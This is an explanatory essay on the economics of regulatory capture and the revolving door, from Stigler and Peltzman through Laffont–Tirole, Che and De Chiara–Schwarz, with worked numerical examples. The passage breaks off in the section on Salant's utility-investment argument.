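# Stigler's theory of regulatory capture and the economics of the revolving door

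## Why industries seek regulation, according to Stigler and Peltzman

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, and critics worry most about movement from the regulator to industry. In 2011, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasters and telephone companies, left to become a vice-president at the cable company Comcast. A little over a year earlier, her vote had been pivotal in a series of decisions that suited the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014) cite the case in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but warn that capture there is plausible but far from proven. The usual legal response is a cooling-off period after leaving office, during which former officials may not take certain jobs or contact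 their old agency.

Economists came to study the revolving door by first asking why an industry would want regulation and what it would give in exchange.

Until the 1960s, few economists asked why industries seek regulation. Most held the public-interest view, that government steps in where a market fails, typically because one firm has a monopoly, and that regulators then hold prices down for everyone's benefit. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, traced this view to the assumptions that markets left alone are fragile and that regulation costs almost nothing. He argued that if the view were right, regulation would appear mainly in concentrated industries and in those that impose large costs or benefits on outsiders. Some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Hardly any researchers who studied airlines, trucking or taxis could identify anything peculiar to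 the business that required the government to fix prices and limit entry.

Much of that research followed from a 1962 study of electricity rates by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Claire Friedland. They compared American states that regulated electricity rates with the roughly one-third that did not, and found a price difference of under 5 percent. Sam Peltzman, also of Chicago, reran the regressions on the original data and reported in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a miscoded variable had shrunk the estimate. Correctly coded, the data implied that regulation had cut prices by about a fourth, though the result was still statistically weak. By then the study had already led economists to stop assuming that regulation achieved its stated purpose and to start measuring its effects. Many of the later studies found that regulation raised prices and protected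 sellers. To explain these findings, Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

### What an industry can get from the state

Stigler starts from the power to coerce, the one resource a state has that even its richest citizens lack. A state can tax, and it can direct the decisions of firms and households without their consent. An industry that gets the state to use this power on its behalf can raise its profits in four ways.

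An industry can seek a direct subsidy from the state, as American airlines did when they collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. It can also seek control over the entry of new rivals. It can ask the state to suppress substitutes for its product or promote complements. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry can seek legally enforced price-fixing, which is useful even when entry is restricted, because a trucking firm that already holds a license can add trucks and undercut the others.

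Stigler argues that industries usually seek regulation rather than cash because a cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing firms would have to share it with them. Control of entry keeps the gain among the firms that lobbied for it. An industry would prefer cash only if new firms could hardly enter it anyway. Stigler's example is the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. National defense, the official reason, does not explain the choice of quotas, since a tariff would also have restricted imports and left the money with the treasury.

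Stigler therefore hypothesizes that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Another is interstate trucking, where the number of licensed firms fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and thousands of prospective truckers applied for certificates every year.

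An industry does not get such favors on the terms a private cartel would choose. Small firms also have votes and representatives in Congress, and under the oil program the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. Hearings and reviews cause costly delays. Outsiders also get a say, so a railroad may have to keep running a line that loses money. Stigler lists these limits on the bargain without developing them, but Peltzman later built a theory around them.

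### Why voters stay out of it

The rest of the community loses more from such a favor than the industry gains, so the oil quotas would have failed in a direct and informed vote. Stigler argues that no such vote takes place because it takes effort to become informed. A person who prefers trains to planes buys a train ticket, and has reason to learn about trains in proportion to how often he travels. A political decision binds everybody at once, and even people who don't travel have a say in it. Citizens cannot vote on every issue, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and no voter gains much by studying any one of the hundreds of matters those representatives decide. The oil quotas cost some 200 million Americans an average of about $25 each per year, which was too little to justify learning how import quotas work, let alone organizing against them, while a refiner had every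 reason to know exactly how large his quota was.

If a representative protects the public by refusing ten large industries their favors, they will fund a more obliging successor, and the people he has saved $25 will barely notice. He cannot build a majority from everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unneeded navy shipyards, because few of them care enough about any one of these favors to vote on it.

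In Stigler's account, an industry obtains regulation from a political party by supplying the two things a party needs, votes and resources. Resources include campaign contributions, a businessman's time as head of a fund-raising committee and jobs for party workers. Winning votes requires expensive campaigns to "educate (or uneducate)" people in the industry and its neighbors. Competition between parties limits what each can demand, since a party that asks too much can lose office to one that asks less. Regulation is harder for a larger industry to obtain, because its larger demands provoke more opposition and each member is tempted to let the others contribute. The group most likely to succeed is therefore a compact one with a great deal at stake per member. Peltzman later described the process as an auction in which the high bidder wins the right to tax everyone else, although Jean-Jacques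 Laffont and Jean Tirole would object that the highest bidder need not win.

### Trucks, railroads and the trouble with the evidence

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. He expected farmers who owned trucks to press for high limits and railroads to press for low ones. He thought the railroads would press hardest where their hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. He also expected the public to accept heavier trucks where the roads were good. So he regressed each state's limit on the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, the average length of a rail haul and the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface.

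All three variables had the expected sign and were statistically significant in the equation for four-wheel trucks, which covered 48 states. Together they accounted for half of the variation between states (R-squared = 0.502). An average rail haul 100 miles longer was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The equation for six-wheel trucks, which covered 46 states, fit much less well (R-squared = 0.243). Road quality, the variable that stands for the general public, was not significant in that equation (t = 1.15), although Stigler's text describes all three variables as significant. His second test, on the year in which states began to license each of eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers, gave still weaker results. Over half of the coefficients on an occupation's size and urban concentration were insignificant, and many of these had the wrong sign. Stigler conceded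 that the results were not robust.

Stigler's truck regression can also be explained by safety, according to an argument from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that Carrigan and Coglianese relay in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Thinly populated states need long rail hauls to reach scattered customers. They also have fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety would allow heavier trucks there. Stigler's equation includes no measure of population density, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from railroad influence. Safety is harder to use as an explanation for the rules in Texas and Louisiana, which Stigler mentions in passing. Both states limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.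 Going on to a second station doesn't make a truck's load more damaging to a road, so the difference in limits is good evidence of railroad influence in those two states.

In 1975 Stigler advised economists to deduce what a law was meant to do from what it actually does. Carpenter's wider complaint, made in the collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, is that this deduction is invalid. An honest and careful drug regulator will have more data on old firms than on new ones, so it will be less uncertain about the old firms and tend to treat them more favorably. The incumbents then gain without having bought anything. Later work has the same problem, and Karthik Ramanna notes in the collection that Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the economics of capture still found the evidence "well short of abundant".

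### Peltzman's compromise price

Peltzman (1976) put Stigler's theory of politics into equations in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, and doing so changed the conclusion. Stigler treated regulation as an auction that one group wins, but in Peltzman's model the regulator divides favors among more than one group.

This regulator wants as much political support as possible, which Peltzman writes as M(p, π). Support falls when the price p rises, because consumers object, and it rises with the industry's profit π, because producers show their gratitude. Profit in turn depends on the price and on cost, so π = f(p, c). The regulator chooses the price that makes M as large as it can be, and at that price

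M_π = −M_p / f_p

Each subscript marks a rate of change. M_π is the support gained from one more dollar of profit. On the right, −M_p is the support gained by cutting the price slightly and f_p is the profit lost from that cut, so their ratio is the support gained per dollar of profit given up. If the two sides differed, the regulator could gain support by raising or lowering the price.

The price that satisfies this condition is below the monopoly price. Because M_π is positive and M_p is negative, f_p must be positive, so a further price increase would still add to profit. At the monopoly price, f_p is zero. A small cut from that price costs producers almost nothing and still pleases consumers, so a regulator who needs support from both will always make it. The regulator would set the monopoly price only if consumers did not mind paying more.

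An invented example illustrates the size of the compromise. Buyers take 10 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 2 to produce, so profit is (p − 2)(10 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (10 − p)²/2. Support M equals profit plus two-thirds of consumer surplus.

| | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Support M |
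|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2 | 0 | 32 | 21.3 |
| Political choice | 4 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Monopoly | 6 | 16 | 8 | 21.3 |

The slope of M is 16/3 − 4p/3, which is zero at a price of 4. Peltzman's condition holds there: f_p is 4, M_p is −4 and M_π is 1. A regulator who starts from the monopoly price and cuts it to 4 takes 4 from the producers and gives consumers 10. The industry still does far better than under competition, and consumers still lose 14 of their 32, so this is capture in a diluted form. How diluted depends on the weight that consumers carry. With a weight of one the regulator would choose the competitive price, and with a weight of zero the monopoly price. (Peltzman assumes diminishing political returns to profits and price cuts; the fixed weight keeps the arithmetic short.)

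In the example, a regulator gains 2.7 units of support by taking over either a monopoly or a competitive industry. He would gain almost nothing from an industry with a few rivals, where the price is already near 4. Peltzman suggests that this is why American governments regulated railroads, telephones and electric utilities at the monopoly end, and trucking, taxicabs and barbers at the competitive end. He admits that his explanation does not account for the many competitive retail and manufacturing markets that governments never regulated.

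Peltzman tested his model on airline fares. Longer flights cost less per mile. An airline free to maximize profit would raise its markup over cost with distance only up to about 600 miles, because ground transport hardly competes with longer flights. A regulator seeking support would spread part of the saving on long flights over all passengers, so the markup would keep rising beyond 600 miles. Across 29 city pairs in 1968, the markup rose with distance at the same rate below and above 600 miles. By 1974 this pattern had disappeared. The CAB had let fares on the shortest routes more than double to bring fares into line with costs, and Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend his model offered any insight into that change.

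### The objection from deregulation

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed most controls on prices and entry in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications. Carrigan and Coglianese argue that this is hard to explain if incumbents obtain barriers to entry and have the political strength to keep them. They also point to the consumer and environmental rules of the 1970s, which the affected industries fought.

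Stigler never claimed that industry always wins, which partly answers the counterexamples. He allowed for onerous regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and wrote that large industries do not get everything they want. But a theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute. As early as 1974, Posner complained that the theory was "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it".

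Peltzman, who reassessed the theory in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), draws part of his answer from experience. In his essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he recalls serving in 1970–71 on a government committee that wanted to let railroads and truckers compete. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed the plan, telling the committee that most House members had truckers and a local of the truck drivers' union in their districts. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within about five years all of it was law. The lobby still opposed the reform, but the profits that once paid for money-losing railroad services had disappeared, the bankrupt Penn Central railroad was costing Congress billions, and with inflation high a politician could gain from falling prices in a major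 industry.

A regulator who weighs several groups against each other could well behave that way when the balance between them changes, so the episode fits Peltzman's version of the theory better than Stigler's. But this explanation was made after the fact. Peltzman himself concludes that economists lack a good theory of how regulation begins and ends, and that capture best explains what happens once an agency exists. Susan Dudley, in the same collection, credits Stigler's ideas with helping to bring about deregulation, although his theory gives ideas very little influence over policy.

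### How little they wrote about regulators' careers

Stigler's article contains almost nothing about agency staff or their careers. He never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, he makes little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who run agencies. His one remark about private reward concerns legislators. He conjectures that legislative leaders receive much of their pay as "extra-political payments", and argues that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers. A company can therefore reward a congressman, without his leaving office, by sending work to his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician.

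Stigler discusses regulators on the last page of his paper. He writes that criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads makes as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argues that anyone who wants a different commission must change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". He does not explain how the carriers were rewarding commissioners or what the other basis might be.

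In Peltzman's model, an industry's money matters only because it reduces opposition at the polls. He notes in an aside that a more general model could let money benefit the regulator directly, and that "money" could then include "employment of former regulators". He did not build that model, but in 1993 he listed "jobs in the political afterlife" among the things industries bid with. Posner had observed in 1974 that working at an agency often raises what a person can later earn in private business, and that an employee who hopes for such a job has a reason to work hard and show ability. Neither Peltzman nor Posner worked out whether the prospect of these jobs does more to make regulators favor the industry or to make them work harder.

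## A future job as payment for leniency

Stigler and Peltzman explain what an industry can offer a political party, but not how it gets an unelected regulator with her own interests to act on its behalf. They also don't explain why the government, which pays her salary and could order her to serve the public, cannot stop her. One possible answer is the quid pro quo mechanism, in which the regulator is lenient now in return for an industry job later, whether or not anyone states the bargain.

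The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the logic of such exchanges. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, noted that no one had yet modeled capture as a problem between a principal, who gives the orders, and an agent, who knows more about the job. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published their model in 1991. In the model, the government cannot simply forbid capture because Congress lacks the time and expertise to study a firm's technology. It relies on an agency, which can keep what it learns to itself. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, traced officials' discretionary power to this information advantage.

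### What the firm gains from silence

In the model, Congress pays a monopoly, such as an electric utility, to supply a service. The firm's costs depend on whether its technology is good or bad and on how hard its managers work to save money. Congress observes the total cost but not the technology or the effort behind it. A firm with good technology can therefore pass for one with bad technology, put in less effort and still produce at the expected cost. The firm earns extra profit, called an information rent, because the government does not know how low its costs could be.

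An invented example shows how the rent arises. A firm produces seven units, and its managers can cut the cost of each unit by e through effort that costs them e²/2. Congress wants a high-cost firm to cut its unit cost by 6, so it reimburses the firm's costs and adds a fee of 18 to compensate the managers. A low-cost firm starts with a unit cost that is 2 lower. It can reach the same figure with a cut of only 4, which costs its managers 8, and it collects the same fee of 18. Its information rent is 10. In general,

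rent = ψ(e) − ψ(e − d)

where ψ is the managers' cost of effort, e is the cut that Congress requires of a high-cost firm and d is the low-cost firm's head start. Each further cut takes more effort than the last, so the rent grows with e. The harder Congress pushes a high-cost firm to save, the more a low-cost firm gains by posing as one.

The agency tries to find out whether the firm's costs are high or low, and it finds either proof or nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that it can hide proof but cannot invent it, since Congress can check evidence but cannot check a claim that the search found nothing. Proof of high costs doesn't matter to the firm, because a high-cost firm earns no rent with or without it. Proof of low costs would let Congress take away the firm's whole rent. The firm's stake, here 10, is what it gains if the regulator hides what she knows, and is therefore the most it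 would pay her to do so.

That gives the firm and the regulator a reason for collusion, a hidden agreement against the government that employs her. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are possible but uncommon, and that the hope of a future job with the regulated firm or its lawyers is more pervasive. A firm can also cultivate friendships with officials, refrain from criticizing the agency in public, or help elected politicians with influence over it. On jobs, they quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that a military officer who takes "too strong a hand in controlling contractor activity" may damage his chances of a second career. This is only one insider's impression of an exchange in which nobody has to make an offer.

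### The price of an honest report

Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for evidence. It doesn't have to match the stake in full, because favors lose value on the way from the firm to the official. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, and most officials would rather have the money than a lavish dinner of the same price. If the firm must spend k dollars to give the official one dollar's worth of benefit, the condition that prevents collusion is

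R ≥ S / k

where R is the government's reward for evidence of low costs and S is the stake. With a stake of 10 and a k of 1.25, the most the firm can offer is worth 8 to the official, so a reward of 8 is enough.

Congress can also shrink the stake by asking the high-cost firm to cut its unit cost by 4 instead of 6. The fee then falls to 8. A low-cost firm now needs a cut of only 2, which takes effort worth 2 from its managers, so its rent falls to 6 and a reward of 4.8 is enough. But this is wasteful when the firm really does have high costs, because its seven units cost 14 more to produce while its managers save effort worth only 10.

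In return for that net loss of 4, Congress pays 4 less in rent whenever a low-cost firm escapes detection, and 3.2 less in reward whenever the agency finds proof that a firm's costs are low. These payments are transfers, so they harm society only through the taxes that fund them. Laffont and Tirole put that harm at about 30 cents per dollar raised in the United States. A reduction of the size in the example is therefore worthwhile only if low costs are likely enough.

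In their model, it is always worthwhile to reduce the stakes somewhat. The threat of collusion moves contracts away from fixed-price, under which the firm keeps every dollar it saves, and toward cost-plus, under which the government reimburses whatever the firm spends. Tirole adds that governments also reduce the stakes by making officials follow rigid rules instead of using their own information.

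If Congress gets the contracts right, no firm pays an official to hide anything. Laffont and Tirole call visible collusion the tip of the iceberg, because the larger loss comes from the contracts and rules that governments adopt to prevent it. An absence of scandals would therefore not show that capture is harmless. But this makes the theory hard to test, because the weak incentives it predicts have other explanations. Tirole himself argues that governments may choose weak incentives to protect quality, which a firm under pressure to cut costs might sacrifice.

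### Groups that cannot buy influence

Laffont and Tirole object to Stigler's political auction because the agency in their model can sell only its silence, which is worthless to some groups however much they could pay.

Laffont and Tirole give the example of a factory that pollutes more as it produces more. When Congress doesn't know the factory's costs, it asks for less cost-cutting to limit the rent. If the factory's technology is bad, this raises prices and lowers output, so residents who dislike the pollution gain when the agency hides proof of high costs. The factory's customers have no reason to pay for silence, because they want more output and that requires a well-informed Congress. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that suffers from the government's ignorance. The same residents would have no power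 if cleaner air came from equipment whose cost the agency was investigating, because a better-informed Congress would order more of the equipment.

Opposing groups don't necessarily cancel each other out, either. If the residents organize, Congress reduces their stake by letting an uninvestigated factory produce more. Higher output makes cost-cutting more valuable, so Congress asks for more of it, and the low-cost factory's rent rises. This holds only if Congress cannot do without the factory. Otherwise, Congress may shut down a high-cost factory, and the rent disappears. A firm's own influence can also hurt it. The low-cost firm in the earlier example would have kept a rent of 10 instead of 6 if everyone had known that it couldn't reward the agency.

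These results assume that Congress wants to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. In Stigler's theory, legislators need the industry's votes and money, so they would have little reason to write contracts that keep its stake small. The model therefore explains how an industry might capture an agency against the government's wishes, but it does not replace Stigler's account of how an industry might win over the government itself.

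### Why a job can work better than a bribe

*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work that won Tirole the Nobel prize in economics, notes that "bribe" in this model is shorthand for any favor, including a lucrative job. A job differs from cash only in k, the cost to the firm of providing a dollar's worth of benefit. This cost is probably low for a job, since hiring is usually legal and the firm gets some work for its money. Against a stake of 10, a reward of 5 would protect the government if k were 2, but the reward would have to be 10 if k were 1.

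But Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm keeps its promise. An official who has hidden evidence cannot sue if the firm never gives her the job, and the firm already has the leniency it wanted by the time she leaves the agency.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, suggest that a firm keeps its promise of a job to a lenient official so that her successors will be lenient too. In their model, a firm seeks approval for a new product in every period, each time from a different official. An official who finds proof that the product is unsafe can sometimes hide it, and she does so as long as the firm has given good jobs to earlier officials who raised no objection. If the firm ever fails to reward such an official, all later ones report the truth.

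A secret bribe cannot build this kind of reputation. Later officials don't see whether the firm paid, so it loses nothing by keeping the money. Paying in advance is no better, because the official can pocket the bribe and report the truth anyway. A hire, by contrast, is public, and in many industries the job title is enough to indicate the salary. The firm can also tell a court that it wanted the official's skills. Since no one has to propose a deal, there may be nothing for a whistleblower to reveal. (If the two sides have some reliable way to enforce a secret deal, bribes can replace jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz think this may be why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones.)

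In the example they use for their figures, approval is worth 20 to the firm, half of all products are unsafe, and an official who finds proof can hide it one time in five, at a cost to herself of 0.5. If the firm values next period's profit at 90 percent of today's, it can credibly offer a salary up to 2.8 above what other employers would pay. This is far below 20, mainly because the firm cannot tell an official who hid proof from one who found nothing, and has to reward both. Five out of six of the officials it rewards in this example have hidden nothing, so a well-paid job for an official who reported no proof is poor evidence that she did anything wrong.

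The firm must also value future profit enough to keep its promise. If it valued next period's profit at less than about 23 percent of today's, it could not credibly offer enough to cover the official's cost of 0.5. Capture through jobs is therefore most likely where a firm and an agency deal with each other often.

Firms might instead hire former regulators for their access to old colleagues. De Chiara and Schwarz propose a way to distinguish the two motives. A ban on contacting the old agency should reduce hiring if firms are paying for access, but it should make no difference if they are paying for a reputation among current officials for rewarding leniency.

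### Which jobs to forbid

A ban on all industry jobs would end this form of capture, but it would waste what officials have learned. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a ban that depends on the official's report. An official may join the industry after reporting that a product is unsafe, but not after reporting nothing. The firm can then hire only people whose reports went against it, so it cannot use jobs to reward leniency.

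The table uses their formulas to compare the policies, with the numbers above and a harm of 30 from an unsafe product. It shows the net benefit to society per period when an official's expertise is worth 1 to the firm and when it is worth 4.

| Policy | Expertise worth 1 | Expertise worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all industry jobs | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ban only after a report that favors the firm | 10.5 | 12.0 |
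| No ban, reward for unfavorable reports | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| No ban, capture tolerated | 9.9 | 13.0 |

The conditional ban does better than the blanket ban whenever expertise has any value, because it prevents capture equally well and still lets some officials move. When expertise is valuable enough, having no ban does better still, even though it allows some capture. The economist Yeon-Koo Che had argued in 1995 for tolerating some collusion for a different reason, that it can encourage regulators to monitor harder.

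The results in the table also depend on the cost of public money. De Chiara and Schwarz set it at a dollar for each dollar of reward, which can include political resentment of bonuses for civil servants. If the cost were 30 cents, as in Laffont and Tirole, rewarding unfavorable reports would beat the conditional ban by 10.65 to 10.5, even with expertise worth 1. So the case against the blanket ban is much stronger than the case for preferring the conditional ban to a reward.

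American procurement rules already include a temporary conditional ban, under which officials who award a contract above a set value may not accept pay from the contractor. De Chiara and Schwarz would extend the idea to patent examiners and to the outside experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. A conditional ban works only where a decision clearly favors one side. It is hard to say whether a fine that a prosecutor obtained was harsh, for example, and a blanket ban may be the only effective kind in such cases. A conditional ban would also give officials who want an industry job a reason to fabricate evidence against firms, so firms need a right of appeal. A firm eager to hire knowledgeable officials might also spend too little on safety, because it can hire them only after they find something wrong.

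A cooling-off period is a weaker measure because it only postpones the job. The firm still has the same reason to keep its promise when the wait ends, since later officials are watching. But a delayed job is worth less to the official, so the government can keep her honest with a smaller reward of its own. In an earlier version of their paper, De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) conclude that this saving is the only reason to impose a finite wait. Because delay also wastes expertise, they would impose it only after reports that favored the firm. They doubt that one length suits every agency, and warn that a badly chosen one can leave the firm, the official and the public worse off.

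### Paying officials enough to refuse

A government can also let officials take industry jobs later but make honesty more valuable to them. Stigler took this approach with his Chicago colleague Gary Becker three years after his article on regulation. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed that governments monitor enforcers and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that a corrupt official has something to lose. Part of the pay would be a pension that officials forfeit if the government dismisses them for misconduct. Without it, an official close to retirement would have little reason to refuse a bribe.

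The sum needed to deter a bribe depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a bribe is worth 30 to an official if no one finds out, and one bribe in four is detected, in which case she loses both the bribe and her post. Her expected gain is 22.5, so she must stand to lose at least 90 in extra pay and pension if caught. In general, if b is the bribe and p is the chance of detection, she must stand to lose at least b(1 − p)/p.

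This is expensive, because the government has to overpay honest officials too. Becker and Stigler would recover the money through an entrance fee, which recruits should be willing to pay because the post pays so well. But many recruits could not afford a large fee before they had earned anything.

The remedy also works better against bribes than against job offers. An official who hopes to join the industry intends to resign anyway, so the threat of dismissal means little to her and only her pension is at risk. The government must also prove misconduct before it can take the pension away, which is difficult when the hire is legal and no one made an explicit deal. If it could prove misconduct in only one case in a hundred, the pension would have to be worth 99 times as much as the favor to deter her. The government could avoid having to prove anything by withholding the pension from everyone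 who takes an industry job, but that would also penalize officials whom firms hire for their knowledge.

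## A future job as a reason to regulate well

Posner remarked that the hope of an industry job can make officials work harder. Two decades later, *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) presented a model in which this can happen. Che kept the danger that Laffont and Tirole had described, that a regulator might hide evidence in return for a favor, and asked how else the prospect of a job affects her work.

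In Che's model, a government employs a regulator to monitor a firm but cannot pay her directly for effort. The firm wants to keep damaging evidence from the government. It also wants to employ able people, and it judges the regulator's ability partly by how she regulates. She decides how much to invest in skills that industry values and how hard to monitor. If she finds damaging evidence, she may try to strike a side deal with the firm, and she may later go to work there. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that the parties deal with each other only once and that a job is just one form a side deal can take.

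Most criticism of the revolving door concerns what a regulator does once she has evidence. Che also looks at what she does before she has it, because a regulator who finds no evidence is of little use, even if she would never hide any.

### Learning what industry will pay for

In the schooling mechanism, the regulator learns about rules and firms, and industry will later pay for that knowledge. A bank examiner who hopes to join a bank might study how banks value complicated loans, which would also help her notice when a bank has overvalued them. Che's argument assumes that skill at regulating and skill that industry values are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more productive.

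Suppose a course of study requires effort worth 6 from the examiner, raises her later industry pay by 8 and makes her regulation worth 5 more to the public. Her government salary is the same either way. She takes the course only if the law lets her join the industry later, so the public loses 5 under a ban. A cooling-off period that reduced her later gain from 8 to 5 would do the same damage, because the course would no longer be worth the effort.

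The result reverses if the skills compete for her time. An examiner who spends her evenings getting to know bank executives may raise her market value just as much while inspecting fewer loans. Che claims only that the effect on regulation may be favorable, and whether it is favorable will vary by agency.

### Being tough to show ability

In the signaling mechanism, the regulator does demanding work well to show future employers her ability. Che finds that this may make her more aggressive toward the firm. The firm can still have reason to hire the official who caught it, because by then the case is over and it can use the same ability on its own side.

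The prospect of an industry job gives regulators a reason to be tough only if firms hire for ability and toughness comes more easily to able regulators. Suppose that building a difficult case takes effort worth 2 from an able regulator and 6 from a less able one, and that industry pays 4 more to someone it believes to be able. The able regulator gains 2 by building the case, while the less able one would lose 2, so employers can treat the case as proof of ability. If the less able regulator could build it with effort worth 3, both would do so and employers could no longer tell them apart. If firms instead hired people for their friends inside the agency, neither regulator would have a reason to build the case.

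Extra toughness isn't always good for the public. A regulator who wants to impress employers has a reason to choose cases they will notice, such as technically difficult accounting cases, over simple frauds that hurt more people. She might also stay tough even when the costs to firms and their customers exceed the benefit.

Che's assumption that the parties deal with each other only once matters a great deal here. If later officials are watching, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm that hired its toughest regulator would show her successors that being tough can lead to a job, giving them a reason to be tough too. Signaling is therefore more plausible when the future employer is not the regulated firm. For example, a law firm that defends companies against the agency loses nothing if the agency's staff become more aggressive, and may gain clients.

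### Why a government might tolerate some deals

Che argues that collusion itself can benefit the government. A regulator can sell her silence only if she has found evidence that the firm wants hidden, so the hope of a side deal makes her monitor harder. Some of these deals fail, and the government then receives evidence that she would not otherwise have looked for.

An invented example shows how far this argument goes. Evidence against the firm is worth 100 to the public. If the regulator puts in effort e, she finds it with probability e, at a cost to herself of 12.5e². A side deal would pay her 20, but half of all attempted deals fail, and she then reports what she found. On a flat salary with no deals she gets nothing for finding evidence, so she doesn't look. If the government tolerates deals, evidence is worth 10 to her on average. She chooses e to make 10e − 12.5e² as large as possible,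 which gives an effort of 0.4. If the government instead pays her 20 for evidence, she chooses 0.8. (That reward is just enough to match the side deal, as the condition that prevents collusion requires.)

| Policy | Effort | Chance that evidence reaches the government | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, no deals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat pay, deals tolerated | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Official reward of 20 for evidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64 |

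Tolerance beats a bare ban, but the reward does much better than either because it doubles her effort and all the evidence she finds reaches the government. This ranking depends on how much the evidence is worth. If it were worth only 25 to the public, tolerance would bring a gain of 5, while the reward would bring a gain of 4 because paying 20 would use up most of the benefit.

The example also favors tolerating collusion. If deals fail with probability f, the public gains 80f(1 − f), which is largest when half of them fail. When only one deal in ten fails, the regulator works hard but sells almost everything she finds, and the gain falls to 7.2. It is also 7.2 when nine in ten fail, because she then puts little effort into looking. A government that wanted to use collusion this way would have to keep deals unreliable without eliminating them, and it is hard to see how it could adjust the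 failure rate of deals it isn't supposed to know about.

The zero in the first row depends on the assumption that only money motivates her. Suppose she also takes professional pride in reporting evidence, and this pride is worth 10 to her. Under a ban, she now chooses an effort of 0.4 and reports everything she finds, for a public gain of 40. If deals are tolerated, she raises her effort to 0.6, but half of what she finds goes unreported and the gain is 30. A wish to impress future employers with successful cases would have the same effect as pride. So the more a regulator cares about signaling her ability, the weaker the argument for letting her make deals.

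Other economists reached different conclusions about tolerating corruption. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and can take bribes from it. They too found that a higher penalty for corruption can backfire, since it may lead to more pollution. A likely reason is that an inspector who expects less from bribes inspects less. But they concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and that society should eliminate it. Olsen and Torsvik (1998), in *Collusion and Renegotiation in Hierarchies*, found another case in which the prospect of corruption helps the employer, here because of how it affects dealings over time.

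Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, attribute results like Che's to restrictions on the contracts the government can write. In the example, the restriction is the flat salary. Tolerance loses most of its appeal once the government can pay for evidence.

Khalil and his colleagues also explain why a government might hesitate to pay rewards. A reward is safe when it depends on hard evidence, which the official cannot make up. A police officer who receives a bonus for catching drunk drivers still needs a blood test. But a court may accept the officer's word that a driver ran a red light, so a bonus for those cases gives a corrupt officer a reason to threaten innocent drivers. Khalil and his colleagues conclude that an employer should never allow such extortion but may sometimes benefit from allowing bribery. A bribe at least costs the guilty something, whereas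 extortion punishes people who behaved well. They propose making evidence harder to manipulate, which would remove the need to choose between the two.

A government that cannot pay rewards could use the prospect of an industry job instead. De Chiara and Schwarz find that their conditional ban, which permits an industry job only after a report that goes against the firm, is especially attractive when evidence takes effort to find. Suppose the firm would pay the regulator in the example 10 more than other employers would, for her skills alone. Under the ban, she would choose the same effort of 0.4 as when the government tolerates deals, but she would report everything she found. The public would gain 40 instead of 20, and the government would pay her nothing extra.

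### Jobs that keep a utility investing

Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995), published in the same issue of the RAND Journal of Economics as Che's article, defends the revolving door on other grounds. It focuses on whether public utilities, such as electricity and telephone companies, invest enough.

A utility's investments are hard to reverse. Suppose a power plant costs 100 to build and is worth 150 to customers, and the regulator promises prices that will bring the company 120. Once the plant exists, the company will run it at any price that covers fuel and wages. The regulator can then please customers by cutting prices to that level, leaving the company with a loss of 100. A manager who expects this doesn't build the plant, even though both the company and its customers would have gained from it at the promised prices.

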